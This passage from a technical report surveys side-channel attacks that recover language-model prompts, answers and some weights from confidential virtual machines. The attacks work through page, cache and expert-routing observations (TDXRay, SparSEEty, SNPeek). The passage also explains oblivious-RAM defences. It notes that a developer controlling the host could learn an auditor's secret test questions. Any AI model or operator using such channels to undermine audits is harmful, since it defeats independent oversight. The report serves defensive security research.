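These figures are for a single read. A real program accesses many pages, and their order can reveal information that no single access does. For example, two functions may share a page, but a program may reach them from different places, so the pages it accessed earlier may show which function it called.

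### From SGX to confidential virtual machines

*Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) showed how much an operating system could learn from page numbers alone. The paper describes attacks on a broad class of systems that protect an application from the operating system but still let it manage the application's memory pages. Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on two research prototypes: Haven, which was designed to run on Intel's SGX, and InkTag, which relies on a trusted hypervisor. SGX reveals the page number to the operating system but hides the position within the page, so they used only page numbers on both prototypes. They ran the tests on ordinary computers, not on SGX chips.

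They attacked three widely used pieces of software, each of which followed a different path through memory for different data:

- A font library runs different drawing instructions for each letter. From one run, Xu and colleagues recovered the full text of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, nearly 40,000 words, without a single error. They repeated the test ten times on each prototype with the same result.
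- A spell checker looks up each word in a dictionary whose entries lie on different pages. Page numbers alone identified about 64% of the novel's words exactly on Haven. With a statistical model of English to choose between the remaining candidates, the figure rose to 89%.
- An image decoder takes a shortcut when part of a picture is plain. This gave away the outlines of photographs and logos.

Earlier side-channel attacks usually had to observe the same computation many times to average out noise, so most targeted cryptographic keys, which programs use repeatedly. Page numbers contain no such noise, so the attack could recover a whole document from a single run. It required the exact version of each program and a careful manual study of its code. It also increased the font library's running time from about 5 seconds to 19 on Haven, and from 9 seconds to 280 on InkTag. Two years later, Hähnel,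 Cui and Peinado added two more channels in *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems*.

Confidential virtual machines move the operating system inside the protected area, so the hypervisor replaces it as the untrusted manager of memory. AMD's SEV-SNP prevents the hypervisor from secretly rearranging the virtual machine's pages, but not from observing which ones it uses. Intel's TDX goes further by placing a small Intel-signed program, the TDX module, between the host and the virtual machine to control the page records. However, the module still has to let the host manage memory. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) obtained page-level and cache-line-level traces on all three Intel server processors they tested, and used them to recover users' prompts to language models.

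Intel also built a countermeasure against single-stepping, an attack in which the host pauses the enclave after every instruction to get a much more detailed view. Researchers at the University of Lübeck found a weakness in the countermeasure in 2024. In its security announcement *TDXDown* (2024), Intel said it had updated the countermeasure, which it described as "defense-in-depth", meaning an extra layer of protection.

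Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues then overcame the updated version in *TDXploit* (2025). They could single-step a TDX virtual machine with more than 99.99% accuracy, higher than without the countermeasure. Working from the host, they recovered an encryption key after observing 8,986 encryptions, and the secret behind one-time login codes after observing a single run. The encryption program used lookup tables, so it had the same weakness as the eight-entry example. An oblivious program would have given them far less to observe, even when they single-stepped it.

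### What SNPeek measured on AMD processors

SNPeek is an open-source toolkit that records what a hostile hypervisor can observe of an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine and estimates how much those observations reveal. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Google, tested it on three kinds of software that companies run in enclaves to protect users' data. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is 0 when the attacker does no better than the best guess without the side channel and 1 when the attacker is always right.

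One program, from Google's Project Oak, lets a client look up an entry in a database without the operator learning which one. Zhang and colleagues could tell individual lookups apart in a database of 1,000 entries by the pages and cache lines each lookup accessed. Longer entries also filled more cache lines, which revealed their size. The researchers found these differences by hand, and automating the whole attack would take further work.

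The researchers then tested a version that reads the entire database for every lookup, like the program that reads all eight entries. They trained a classifier on page traces to distinguish ten lookups of the first entry from nine of the first and one of the last. Its advantage was only 0.03, so reading everything was effective against page observation. But this version still leaked information through changes in the encrypted data, a leak that a fixed access pattern doesn't prevent.

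The second program counts what users submit and reports only the popular items. Google uses a version of it to find new words for its phone keyboard. Zhang and colleagues took most of their measurements on a simpler program, which they expected to leak less. In one test, the attacker submitted the same web address 99 times, and the target then submitted either that address or a different one. The attacker could tell which every time from the number of memory pages the program touched.

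In a harder test, the target's web address came from a list of 1,000 popular sites. The attacker could tell without error whether it was one of 301 sites whose endings might hint at the user's country or language. The attacker's advantage in naming the exact site among those 301 was 0.44. If the best blind guess were right 10% of the time, that advantage would raise the success rate to about 50%. The test assumed that the attacker knew how popular each site was and could submit fake data. The attacker also combined memory addresses with other signals, including changes in the encrypted memory. An audit that accepts questions only from the auditor would give the host less help, because the host could not submit its own.

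Zhang and colleagues also looked for a defence with less overhead than making the whole program oblivious. They added a random number of dummy entries to hide how many different addresses users had submitted. This protected the final stage of the count, but an attacker could still use the pages touched in an earlier stage, because that access pattern still depended on the data.

In the third test, a program leaked data on purpose. Some enclave services let outside companies run their own code on users' data inside a sandbox. Zhang and colleagues wrote code that signalled the data to a cooperating host through its use of memory. It sent 497 kilobits a second without errors by changing the encrypted memory in ways the host could see. They confirmed that a version using page accesses also worked.

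This result matters for audits in which one side's hidden code runs next to the other side's secrets. Sandboxes and lists of approved functions block the ordinary ways to send data out of the enclave, but the code can still leak secrets through the memory addresses it accesses if its owner also controls the host. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the code and controlled the host, so the evaluators had to trust Google not to leak their secrets this way.

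### Who should prevent the leaks

AMD's security bulletin *SNPeek* (2026) classed everything that Zhang and colleagues had demonstrated as "already known, documented, and out of scope". AMD's published threat model, the list of attacks SEV-SNP is meant to withstand, excludes these channels. The company pointed to features in its Zen 5 processors that address the leaks through visible ciphertext and performance counters, and advised programmers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. AMD gave much the same answer in May 2026 about the work by Hornetz and colleagues, in AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), and about a further channel, in AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026).

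Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) attributes the attack to secret-dependent memory accesses and "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources. According to Intel, developers of software that runs inside the enclave can prevent such attacks by following the company's guidance.

There is a reasonable case for this position. The attacks do not break the encryption, and the manufacturers openly exclude them from their threat models. Hosts need to manage memory, and Xu and colleagues noted that taking page management away from the operating system would stop their attacks but remove an important feature. Shared caches make processors faster. The programmer can also specify which data is secret, which the hardware has no way to identify on its own.

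However, the guidance is difficult to implement. Intel's *Security Best Practices for Side Channel Resistance* (2019) recommends that code access memory in the same pattern whatever the input, but tells most programmers to use oblivious code written by experts. Most of its detailed advice concerns cryptography, where the secret is usually a short key and experts have already written suitable libraries. Intel also warns that a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can undo the protection when it optimizes the program for speed.

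Zhang and colleagues reply that these methods are often impractical for general software, and that developers have had no systematic way to measure what their programs leak. Hornetz and colleagues similarly argue that developers "lack practical, general-purpose tools" to assess or prevent leaks. Both groups have released tools that help measure leaks. Fixing them is harder, because the secret data in an ordinary program may be large and spread through much of the code. In an audit, the secret data includes every question and answer.

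Intel's claim and the researchers' reply can both be true. An oblivious program reveals nothing through its addresses, as Intel says, but software has to be written that way, and none of the reports on enclave audits describes doing so. The hardware could also provide some of the protection. Hornetz and colleagues suggest letting a virtual machine fix its memory layout at the start, so that the host can no longer block and unblock its pages. This removes some flexibility, but many programs could do without it, and an audit that runs one agreed test and then shuts down seems likely to be one of them. A fixed layout would not prevent observation through the caches, and stopping the cache attacks that Hornetz's team found would require changes to the processor itself.

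## What leaks when a language model runs in an enclave

Most of the arithmetic in a language model uses the same memory addresses whatever text the model processes. The exceptions are a few table lookups and some shortcuts that skip work to save time. Researchers have used these exceptions to reconstruct prompts and answers that a confidential virtual machine was processing. They have recovered far less about the weights of large models.

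### Following a prompt through the model

A language model works on numbers, so a tokenizer in the enclave first splits the auditor's question into tokens and replaces each one with an ID number from a fixed vocabulary. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a common method, byte-pair encoding, does this. The tokenizer breaks a word into characters and looks up each character in a vocabulary table. It then looks up every neighbouring pair in a second table, which lists the pairs that may merge and their priority. It merges the pair with the highest priority and repeats until no pair can merge. In the paper's example, the word "BPE" with its leading space becomes two tokens, one for the space and "B" together and one for "PE". Each lookup reads an address that depends on the text, as in the eight-entry scoring table, although real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands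 of entries.

The model next turns each ID into a list of numbers, called an embedding, by reading the row with that ID from a large table. This is another lookup, and its address identifies the token.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers that consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Suppose one step combines the outputs of three neurons, which are 0.4, 0 and 1.2, and each neuron has its own row of weights. An ordinary "dense" multiplication reads all three rows in order, even the second, which it multiplies by zero. A different question would produce different outputs, but the program would still read the same rows in the same order, so dense multiplication is already oblivious.

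But some software skips reading the second row, because multiplying it by zero always gives zero. The addresses then reveal which neurons were active, and that depends on the text. Mixture-of-experts models skip work in a similar way by design. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines, the router picks 6 of 64 experts.

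Activation functions, the short formulas that a network applies between multiplications, are a less obvious exception. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the code that popular frameworks use for these functions on ordinary processors. PyTorch's version of one function, the sigmoid, relied on a standard exponential routine that follows different paths for different inputs. Its version of softmax, which language models use heavily, had no such branches as long as the processor reported support for certain vector instructions. The safe versions avoided branches because branch-free code is fast, and a different compiler setting could bring the branches back.

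At the end, the model produces the ID of the next token, and the software looks up that ID in a table to turn it into text. This lookup is called detokenization.

| Step | Where it usually runs | Do the addresses depend on the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | Main processor | Yes |
| Embedding lookup | GPU, sometimes main processor | Yes |
| Dense matrix multiplication | GPU | No |
| Activation functions | GPU | In some processor libraries |
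| Skipping inactive neurons | Main processor, or shared with the GPU | Yes |
| Choice of experts | GPU | Yes |
| Detokenization | Main processor | Yes |

The table leaves out some techniques whose leakage is still poorly understood. In May 2026, Forough and colleagues noted that nobody had systematically studied side channels in enclaves from attention, its cache, or speculative decoding. Attention relates each token to earlier ones, and the cache stores intermediate values to speed it up. In speculative decoding, a model checks several guessed tokens at once.

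### The assumption about GPU memory

Several of the "yes" rows matter much less if the host cannot observe which addresses a GPU touches in its own memory. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that it cannot. They include the GPU's memory and cache in the trusted computing base because both sit inside the GPU's package, and they assume that encryption and authentication protect all traffic between the processor and the GPU. The host would then see encrypted data entering the GPU but not what the GPU reads afterwards.

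The host watches a confidential virtual machine mainly by controlling its memory pages and sharing a cache with it. The GPU's firewall keeps the host out of the protected memory. According to Gu and colleagues, the known software attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, including cache attacks, typically require the attacker to share an execution domain with the victim and have direct access to the GPU. A host outside the confidential virtual machine meets neither condition. A physical attacker probing the sealed memory would risk destroying the chip.

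However, this remains an assumption. Gu and colleagues examined how the GPU starts up and how data travels to and from it, but did not measure what a host could infer about addresses inside it. Most of the relevant firmware is closed, so outsiders can't easily check it.

If a host could follow the GPU's memory accesses, it could see which embeddings the model looks up and which experts it uses, so the auditor would need oblivious versions of both operations. A more serious failure of the GPU's protection would expose the weights themselves. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, unlike the earlier H100, encrypts its own memory, although no cloud provider then offered a B100 in protected mode for testing. This encryption would hide the memory's contents, but not necessarily which addresses the GPU accesses. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights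 in GPU memory as an extra defence, warns that a GPU may be able to read the memory of another GPU on the same high-speed interconnect.

The assumption does not help an audit that runs without a GPU. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the main processor ran the whole model, so an analysis of its leaks would have to consider every row in the table.

### Prompts recovered from the tokenizer

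TDXRay shows most clearly that these lookups matter in practice. Hornetz and colleagues ran two small public models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, in an Intel TDX virtual machine with llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. They recorded from the host which parts of the vocabulary table the tokenizer accessed. From these records, they reconstructed 500 single-sentence questions taken from a public dataset, after the virtual machine had processed each one only once.

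They scored each reconstruction by its edit distance from the original, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They divided this by the length of the longer text and subtracted the result from 1. A 50-character question with four wrong characters would score 92%.

| Result over 500 questions | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original | 91.5% | 94.2% |
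| Reconstructed without any error | 287 | 316 |
| Less than half of the text correct | 26 | 14 |

More than half of the reconstructions contained no errors, so the averages understate how complete most of them were. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5 nano, to separate the question from stray fragments that the tokenizer had also looked up. In a second test, they skipped this step and searched the raw output for personal details from 500 invented customer profiles. They found the full credit card number, expiry date and security code for 79.2% of the profiles with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma. Longer items such as home addresses were more likely to contain a mistake, often as small as a slash in place of a full stop.

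The observer needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Developers often build on a public model and keep its vocabulary, so this requirement is easy to meet. A completely private vocabulary would stop the attack as Hornetz and colleagues demonstrated it, at least for an outsider. Moving the model to a GPU would not stop it, because the tokenizer normally stays on the main processor.

A more demanding requirement is for the host to first learn where the vocabulary lies in the enclave's memory. For Llama, the researchers did this in about six hours by sending several thousand prompts themselves. The layout then stayed the same until the program restarted. The accuracy figures assume that this step has already succeeded, and it worked almost perfectly when the researchers tested it separately.

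An ordinary chat service accepts prompts from anyone, so a malicious operator can easily prepare in this way. Accepting only the auditor's prompts would make the published attack harder. But Hornetz and colleagues did not test this restriction as a defence, and an auditor with dangerous or expensive questions might not want to depend on it.

The result is relevant to the Gemini pilot, which combined a TDX virtual machine with an H100. Hornetz and colleagues told Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies about their findings in November 2025, nine months before Google announced the pilot. The findings do not show that the pilot leaked its questions, because the experiments used llama.cpp and no published test covers Google's own serving software. Outside readers also cannot tell whether its tokenizer had any protection.

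### Prompts and answers recovered from skipped neurons

In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the software that skips inactive neurons, not the tokenizer. They also used an Intel TDX virtual machine, running five models of about 7 or 8 billion weights each on PowerInfer. This serving software saves time by reading only the weights it needs for one of the multiplications in each layer.

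In these models, a single neuron's weights in that multiplication take up 6 or 8 kilobytes, more than a memory page, so the page-level view is enough to show which neurons the software used. Jo and colleagues observed only 100 neurons in the first layer, less than 0.03% of the neurons of this kind in any of the models. They compared the pattern for each token with the patterns their own copy of the model produced for possible tokens. They could then rebuild both the prompts and the answers, with BLEU scores above 0.95 for every model and dataset they tested.

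BLEU is a measure that researchers developed to compare machine translations with human ones. It counts how many of the single tokens in a reconstruction also occur in the original, and does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and lowers the score if the reconstruction is too short. A perfect copy scores 1. Take a text of 100 tokens in which two tokens, well apart from each other, are wrong. Each error spoils one single token, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four, so the score is

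(98/100 × 95/99 × 92/98 × 89/97)^(1/4) ≈ 0.95.

BLEU penalises a single error several times, so a score of 0.95 corresponds to about two wrong tokens in a hundred. The score is not directly comparable with the 91.5% and 94.2% from TDXRay, which are measured by character.

The remaining errors can fall on important words. When Jo and colleagues observed only 40 neurons of one model, they recovered a question about "19 April 1984" with the year as 2001. Such an error would matter to a thief looking for a password, but it would hardly hinder a developer who wanted to know what an auditor was testing.

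The observation slowed the models by only 3.7 to 7.2%, so users would be unlikely to notice. Unlike TDXRay, the attack did not need the host to send any prompts of its own. However, it has three other conditions:

- The main processor must do at least part of the work. Running the whole model on a GPU would defeat the attack. When the researchers assumed that a GPU handled the busier half of the neurons, they could still reconstruct the text perfectly for three models, but the score for a fourth fell to 0.90 and for the fifth to 0.03.
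- The software must skip inactive neurons. Three of the models use activation functions that naturally produce many zeros. The other two, Llama 2 and Gemma, rarely produce exact zeros, so the researchers modified the software to drop the smallest half of the values in each layer.
- The observer must already have the weights of the base model. Small private adjustments to those weights offered little protection. Four of the five models still gave scores of at least 0.98 after such fine-tuning, although the researchers had to observe 200 neurons instead of 100, and the fifth reached 0.91 with 400.

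The second condition limits how widely the result applies, because an audit can turn the skipping off and accept a slower test. The third condition, access to the weights, normally protects users of a commercial chat service from an outside cloud operator, who would not have the weights. In an audit, the developer has them, and the developer is the party from whom the auditor most wants to hide the questions. The third condition therefore gives no protection when the developer also operates the host, as Google did in the pilot.

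### Other routes to the text

Two further studies recovered a model's output from the processor's cache, but on ordinary computers without an enclave. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) used another program on the same machine to monitor the model's embedding lookups. They recovered 80 to 90% of a random API key (a kind of password for software) from a single run, but only about 40% of ordinary English text. A key draws on a small set of tokens, so they could monitor more of the relevant ones. Their method relied on the main processor being able to reach the memory that held the embeddings, which they suspected was due to how NVIDIA's software shares memory between processor and GPU.

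In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) targeted the lookup that turns token IDs back into text. They chose this step because every language model needs it, whatever its design and wherever the rest of it runs. Their program had no special privileges, but it had to share a processor core with the model, and they had to practise the attack on the model beforehand. The attack could reconstruct the meaning of answers from several kinds of models, including one that ran as part of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent.

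Neither result carries over directly to an enclave. The host controls far more of the machine than an ordinary program does, but both attacks used memory pages that the spying program shared with the model, and a confidential virtual machine keeps its private pages separate. Hornetz and colleagues expect detokenization in TDX to leak about as much as tokenization, because each entry in llama.cpp's output table occupies a distinguishable position in memory, but they did not test this. SparSEEty therefore gives more direct evidence that answers can leak from an enclave.

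Expert routing could reveal even more, because the router selects experts separately in every layer. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much these selections reveal about the text in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Each of its 24 layers uses 4 of 32 experts per token. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so one layer's selection can carry up to log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits, and all 24 layers together up to 363 bits. Some selections are more common than others, and Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that this lowers the limit to about 206 bits. The selections in different layers also carry some of the same information, so the true figure is lower still. Identifying one of the 201,088 tokens in the model's vocabulary takes only about 17.6 bits.

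These limits still allow the expert choices to identify the text, and Nuriyev and Kulp found that the choices largely do. A program that used the choices for one token at a time identified 63.1% of tokens correctly. A second program, which used the choices for 32 consecutive tokens together, identified 91.2%. Random errors in the record of choices reduced accuracy but did not prevent reconstruction. Nuriyev and Kulp started with a complete record of the choices in all layers of a known model and did not try to obtain that record from outside. They also did not establish how well the method works on longer texts or on a model other than the one used to train it.

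Ding and colleagues did observe routing from outside, again without an enclave. They report a 99.8% success rate in inferring private details from patients' prompts and 92.8% in reconstructing a model's answers. While a model processes a prompt, it groups the tokens by expert, so an observer learns only how many tokens each expert handled. Those counts were enough to distinguish illnesses, for example, but not to read the prompt word by word. When the model generates its answer, it handles one token at a time, so the observer can see which experts handled each token.

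On GPUs, one of their methods used performance counters, which NVIDIA's protected mode disables. The other exploited the hardware that translates memory addresses. They tested neither method in protected mode. If the assumption about GPU memory holds, an enclave running entirely on a GPU should hide the routing. However, Pour Demain's audit system can deliberately record which experts the model uses, for the auditor to study. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend treating such records as no less sensitive than the text. If an audit agreement sent these records to the developer, it would in effect reveal most of the questions too.

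### What addresses reveal about architecture and weights

Research on stealing models through memory accesses began with networks much smaller than language models. In 2018 Hua, Zhang and Suh studied convolutional networks, then the dominant type in image recognition, running on specialised chips whose traffic with external memory an observer could see. Jo and colleagues cite the work as an early example of inferring a network's design from memory accesses. The 2018 attack also revealed something about the weights, because the chips skipped zeros. A neuron in these networks outputs zero when its input times its weight, plus a fixed number called the bias, falls below zero. The input at which this happens depends on the ratio of the bias to the weight, so observing where the zeros begin reveals the ratio but neither number separately.

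Later attacks used the processor's cache. In 2020 Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas showed that an attacker could use it to learn a network's number of layers and activation functions. Spielman and colleagues, who review this work, note that most software attacks of this kind recovered a network's design but not its precise weights.

The model's design leaks more easily because it determines how much memory the program reads and in what order. A matrix with twice as many rows takes up twice as much memory, whatever numbers it contains. The design of a language model run on the main processor should leak in the same way, even if the memory addresses don't depend on the text. But these studies concerned older and smaller networks, and no one has published a comparable result for the architecture of a current large language model in an enclave, so the question remains open for developers who want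 to keep their architecture secret.

Spielman and colleagues came closest to recovering weights from addresses. They placed a small network with 11 inputs in an Intel SGX enclave and controlled the machine's operating system. The network's activation function used an exponential routine that follows a different path when a number is extremely large or small. By choosing inputs and observing where the path changed, they recovered all 1,200 weights and biases in the first layer with an average error below 1%. This took about 20 runs per value, or some 24,000 in total. In another network they obtained partial information about the second layer, but could not solve for its weights because they could not determine the signs of certain values.

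The attack requires the attacker to be able to input any number, however large. A user of a language model can only choose tokens from a fixed list, and the model rescales the numbers between its layers. Spielman and colleagues say that rescaling or rounding the inputs might prevent the fast version of their attack and leave only partial recovery. They also could not fully recover even a second layer, and a large language model has dozens. Their result is good evidence that activation functions in an enclave need branch-free code, but it does not show how to copy a language model.

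No published attack recovers a large language model's weights from memory addresses alone. Attackers can get at weights by observing changes in encrypted memory or by physically probing the hardware, but both methods use more than addresses.

### Why the auditor is more exposed

Taken together, the address-based attacks of 2026 expose the auditor's questions much more directly than the developer's weights. One reason is that tokenizers and shortcuts access different memory addresses depending on the text, while dense multiplication, which uses most of the weights, reads every weight regardless of its value.

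A question is also a much smaller secret than a model's weights. A question of 50 tokens from Llama 3.2's vocabulary contains at most about 850 bits, at 17 bits per token, while a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 128 billion bits. An observer can reconstruct the question from one short run and use knowledge of ordinary language to fill the gaps, but has no similar way to guess missing weights.

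The observer's position matters as well. The developer already has much of what the published attacks require, while an independent cloud company may not.

| What the attack requires | Developer who is also the host | Independent host |
|---|---|---|
| The vocabulary (TDXRay) | Yes | If it is public |
| The base model's weights (SparSEEty) | Yes | If they are public |
| A chance to send prompts (TDXRay) | Only if the audit allows it | Only if the audit allows it |

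An auditor therefore gains more from an independent host than a developer does, at least where addresses are concerned. A developer could still cooperate with the host by giving it the model's vocabulary and weights.

Researchers have published attacks on prompts but not on weights, which does not guarantee that a developer's weights are safe. Which neurons are active and which experts the router selects depend on the weights as well as the text, and the 2018 work showed that skipped zeros can reveal something about weights. Researchers have also had more reason to study prompts, because ordinary users of private chat services need their prompts protected. A proof that the memory addresses do not depend on the weights would be stronger evidence than the lack of a published attack.

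If an audit runs the model entirely on a GPU and the host cannot see memory accesses there, the main steps that still need protection are tokenization and detokenization. Both are small parts of the computation, and Lee and colleagues have built oblivious versions of them. An audit on an ordinary processor would also have to protect the embedding lookup, use activation functions without branches, and either read every neuron and expert or hide which ones it reads.

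## The definition of oblivious computation and its main constructions

A tokenizer's lookups leak information about the text because the addresses they read depend on it. Reading the whole table for every lookup, as in the eight-entry example, stops the leak but becomes slow when the table has tens of thousands of entries. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on faster methods and on a definition precise enough to prove that a method works.

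### The definition

Write x for a program's secret input and p(x) for the facts about x that may be public, such as its length. A(x) is the program's access pattern when it runs on x. The program is oblivious if, for any two inputs x and y,

p(x) = p(y) implies A(x) ≈ A(y),

where ≈ means that no computationally bounded observer can tell the two access patterns apart. Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026), in *TENNOR*, state this condition for inputs of equal length. They add what it requires of the code, which is that branches, loop lengths and memory indices must not depend on secrets.

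Suppose a developer suspects that the auditor's next question is one of two, both 60 characters long. A coin toss picks one, and the program runs on it while the developer watches every memory address the program accesses and then guesses which question it was. If the program is oblivious, the developer will be right about half the time, with any advantage over chance too small to matter. The definition requires this for every such pair of inputs, including the pair the developer would most like to tell apart.

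"Computationally bounded" rules out an observer with enough computing power to try every possible key. Many constructions need this restriction because they use a keyed function to choose addresses. Shi's lecture notes, *Privacy*, use a stricter definition, in which the two access patterns must have exactly the same probability distribution. This protects against an observer with unlimited computing power, but the definition allows the program to return a wrong answer with negligible probability.

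The designer decides which facts count as public, and the guarantee protects only the rest. Qu and colleagues' oblivious system for training neural networks treats the positions of the non-zero numbers in the input as public and hides only their values. If each position stood for a word, an observer could list the words in the input without breaking the guarantee. They estimate that hiding the positions too would have added at most 0.07% to the running time in their tests.

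The number of memory requests usually stays public as well, even when a method hides which entry each request reads. Lee and colleagues point out that the number of lookups in a tokenizer closely follows the prompt's length but also depends slightly on its content. The usual remedy is padding, which adds dummy requests until every input in the same length class produces the same number. Padding every input to match the longest possible one would hide the length too, but short prompts would then take as long as the longest.

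### Encryption, constant-time code and differential privacy

Shi's definition of obliviousness covers only the addresses and assumes that separate encryption protects the contents. Oblivious methods use new randomness to re-encrypt every value they write back, even if the value is unchanged. Otherwise, an observer who saw the same ciphertext would learn that the value had not changed.

Constant-time programming, used mainly in cryptography, prevents secrets from influencing branches, memory addresses, or the operands of any instruction whose duration depends on its operands. This requirement is stricter than obliviousness. For example, a program that divides one secret number by another is oblivious because it accesses the same addresses every time, but it is not constant-time on processors where division takes longer for some numbers.

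Differential privacy usually concerns the published result of a computation. It requires that changing one record in the data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number the designer chooses. A differentially private program can still leak its whole input through the memory addresses it accesses, and the published result of an oblivious program can reveal everything.

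*Exploring Differential Obliviousness* (2019) applies the weaker standard to the addresses themselves. With ε = 0.1, replacing one question in an audit would change the probability of any access pattern by a factor of at most 1.11. If two sets differ in all 100 questions, however, the permitted factor is e^10, or about 22,000, so this standard gives the set as a whole almost no protection, while full obliviousness protects all of it.

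### Scanning, selecting and sorting

Komargodski and Lin (2020), in *A Logarithmic Lower Bound for Oblivious RAM (for all parameters)*, call a full scan of the table the trivial construction and note that it is perfectly secure. If the table has 65,536 entries of 64 bytes each, every lookup reads all 4 megabytes. No method beats a full scan for very small tables, and Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *H2O2RAM*, put the limit at a few dozen entries.

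To pick out the right entry without a branch, the program in the eight-entry example multiplied each entry by 1 or 0. Another branch-free method is to compute a mask m for each entry, made up entirely of ones if the entry is the right one and entirely of zeros otherwise. The program then updates its result by

result = (m AND entry) OR (NOT m AND result).

The formula replaces the result when m is all ones and keeps it when m is all zeros, and the program executes the same instructions in both cases. Intel and AMD processors also have a conditional move instruction that does this. It loads both values into registers (the processor's innermost storage) whether or not it then copies one over the other.

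Sorting can also be made oblivious by fixing the list of comparisons in advance, whereas ordinary sorting methods choose each comparison based on earlier results. After each comparison, an oblivious sort either swaps the two items or rewrites them in place, and branch-free selection hides which it did. Ken Batcher published a well-known method of this kind in 1968. For four items in any starting order, it compares positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. Starting from 4, 2, 3, 1, the list becomes 2, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 1, 3, then 1, 4, 2, 3, then 1, 3, 2, 4, and finally 1, 2, 3, 4.

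Batcher's method sorts 2^k items with (k² − k + 4) × 2^(k−2) − 1 comparisons, which is 5 for four items and just under 4 million for 65,536. Its main use here is shuffling. A program attaches a secret random number to each item and sorts obliviously by those numbers, which puts the items in a random order that an observer cannot trace.

### Square-root ORAM

Oblivious RAM, or ORAM, is a general method for hiding which item in memory a program is using. Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky introduced it to protect software from piracy. In the usual description, a small trusted client keeps a few secrets and stores everything else on a large server that can observe every request. In an enclave, the client is code that sits between the program and its memory.

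Shi begins with a scheme that is safe only if the program reads each entry at most once. The client shuffles the table once in a secret order, so that every entry sits at a random address. An observer who sees a read at address 41,207 cannot tell which entry it was. But if the program reads that entry again, the observer sees 41,207 again, and can count how often the program uses each entry and learn which entries it uses together. Every practical ORAM therefore has to move an entry after using it.

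Square-root ORAM moves each used entry into a small separate store, the stash. For 65,536 entries, the stash has √65,536 = 256 places, and the shuffled main array also contains 256 dummy entries, or 65,792 in total. Lee and colleagues describe one access as follows:

1. The client reads all 256 places in the stash, looking for the entry.
2. If the entry is not there, the client reads it from its secret address in the main array. If it is there, the client reads the next unused dummy instead.
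3. The client updates the entry if the request was a write, and puts it in the stash.

Suppose the program requests entry 5 twice in a row. For the first request, the client reads address 41,207. Entry 5 is now in the stash, so for the second request the client reads a dummy at address 9,318. The observer sees two full scans of the stash and one read at each of two random addresses, just as it would if the program had requested two different entries.

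After 256 accesses the stash may be full and the dummies may have run out. The client then returns the stash to the main array and obliviously sorts everything into a new secret order. An ordinary access reads only 257 entries, but the reshuffle reads far more. Even one sort with Batcher's method takes about 4 million comparisons, or some 15,600 for each of the 256 accesses. Every comparison reads two entries, so the reshuffle adds about 31,000 reads per access, nearly half as many as a full scan.

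With a larger stash, reshuffles are less frequent but each scan of the stash takes longer. With 2,048 places instead of 256, the scan reads 2,048 entries and the reshuffle adds about 4,000 per access, for a total of roughly 6,000. Lee and colleagues enlarge the stash in their design to reduce reshuffles.

Zheng and colleagues use hierarchical ORAM, a descendant of this method. It replaces the single main array with a series of levels that grow geometrically, each a shuffled hash table. A lookup visits every non-empty level and moves the entry to the smallest level. The small levels fill up quickly and need frequent rebuilding, but the large ones, which take more work to rebuild, rarely need it.

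### Path ORAM

Tree-based ORAM avoids the big reshuffle by moving a few entries at every access. The best-known version is Path ORAM (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012). The server arranges its memory as a binary tree in which every node is a bucket with room for four blocks, and each block holds one table entry or a dummy. For 65,536 entries, the tree has 65,536 leaves and 17 levels, counting the root.

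The client keeps two things. The position map assigns each entry a random leaf, and the entry must be somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. The stash holds the few entries for which the tree has no room at the moment. One access to entry 5 goes like this:

1. The client looks up entry 5 in the position map and finds, say, leaf 41,207. It immediately assigns the entry a new random leaf, say 12,880.
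2. The client reads all 17 buckets on the path to leaf 41,207, which is 17 × 4 = 68 blocks, and puts the real ones in the stash.
3. It finds entry 5 in the stash, and reads or changes it.
4. It writes the same 17 buckets back, starting at the leaf. It fills each with entries from the stash whose own paths pass through that bucket, adds dummies where there is room left, and encrypts all 68 blocks afresh.

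The last step, eviction, can place an entry only in a bucket on its new path. Leaf 41,207 is in the right half of the tree and leaf 12,880 is in the left half, so their paths share only the root. Entry 5 therefore goes into the root bucket, or stays in the stash if that bucket is full. Later accesses move it further down the tree.

The client must not write entry 5 straight to its new leaf. As Shi explains for an earlier tree-based design, an observer who saw that write would recognise the entry the next time the client read that path.

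The accesses are oblivious because each one reads the path to a leaf that the client chose at random and has not yet revealed for that entry. A hundred requests therefore appear as a hundred independent random paths, whether they are for the same entry or different ones. Every sequence of M paths has the same probability, (1/65,536)^M.

Most of the mathematical work is in showing that the stash stays small. For buckets of five blocks, Stefanov and colleagues prove that the probability of more than R entries remaining in the stash is at most 14 × 0.6002^R, which is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ for R = 90. Their experiments indicate that buckets of four are enough and that the tree can have one fewer level, which would reduce the 68 blocks to 64.

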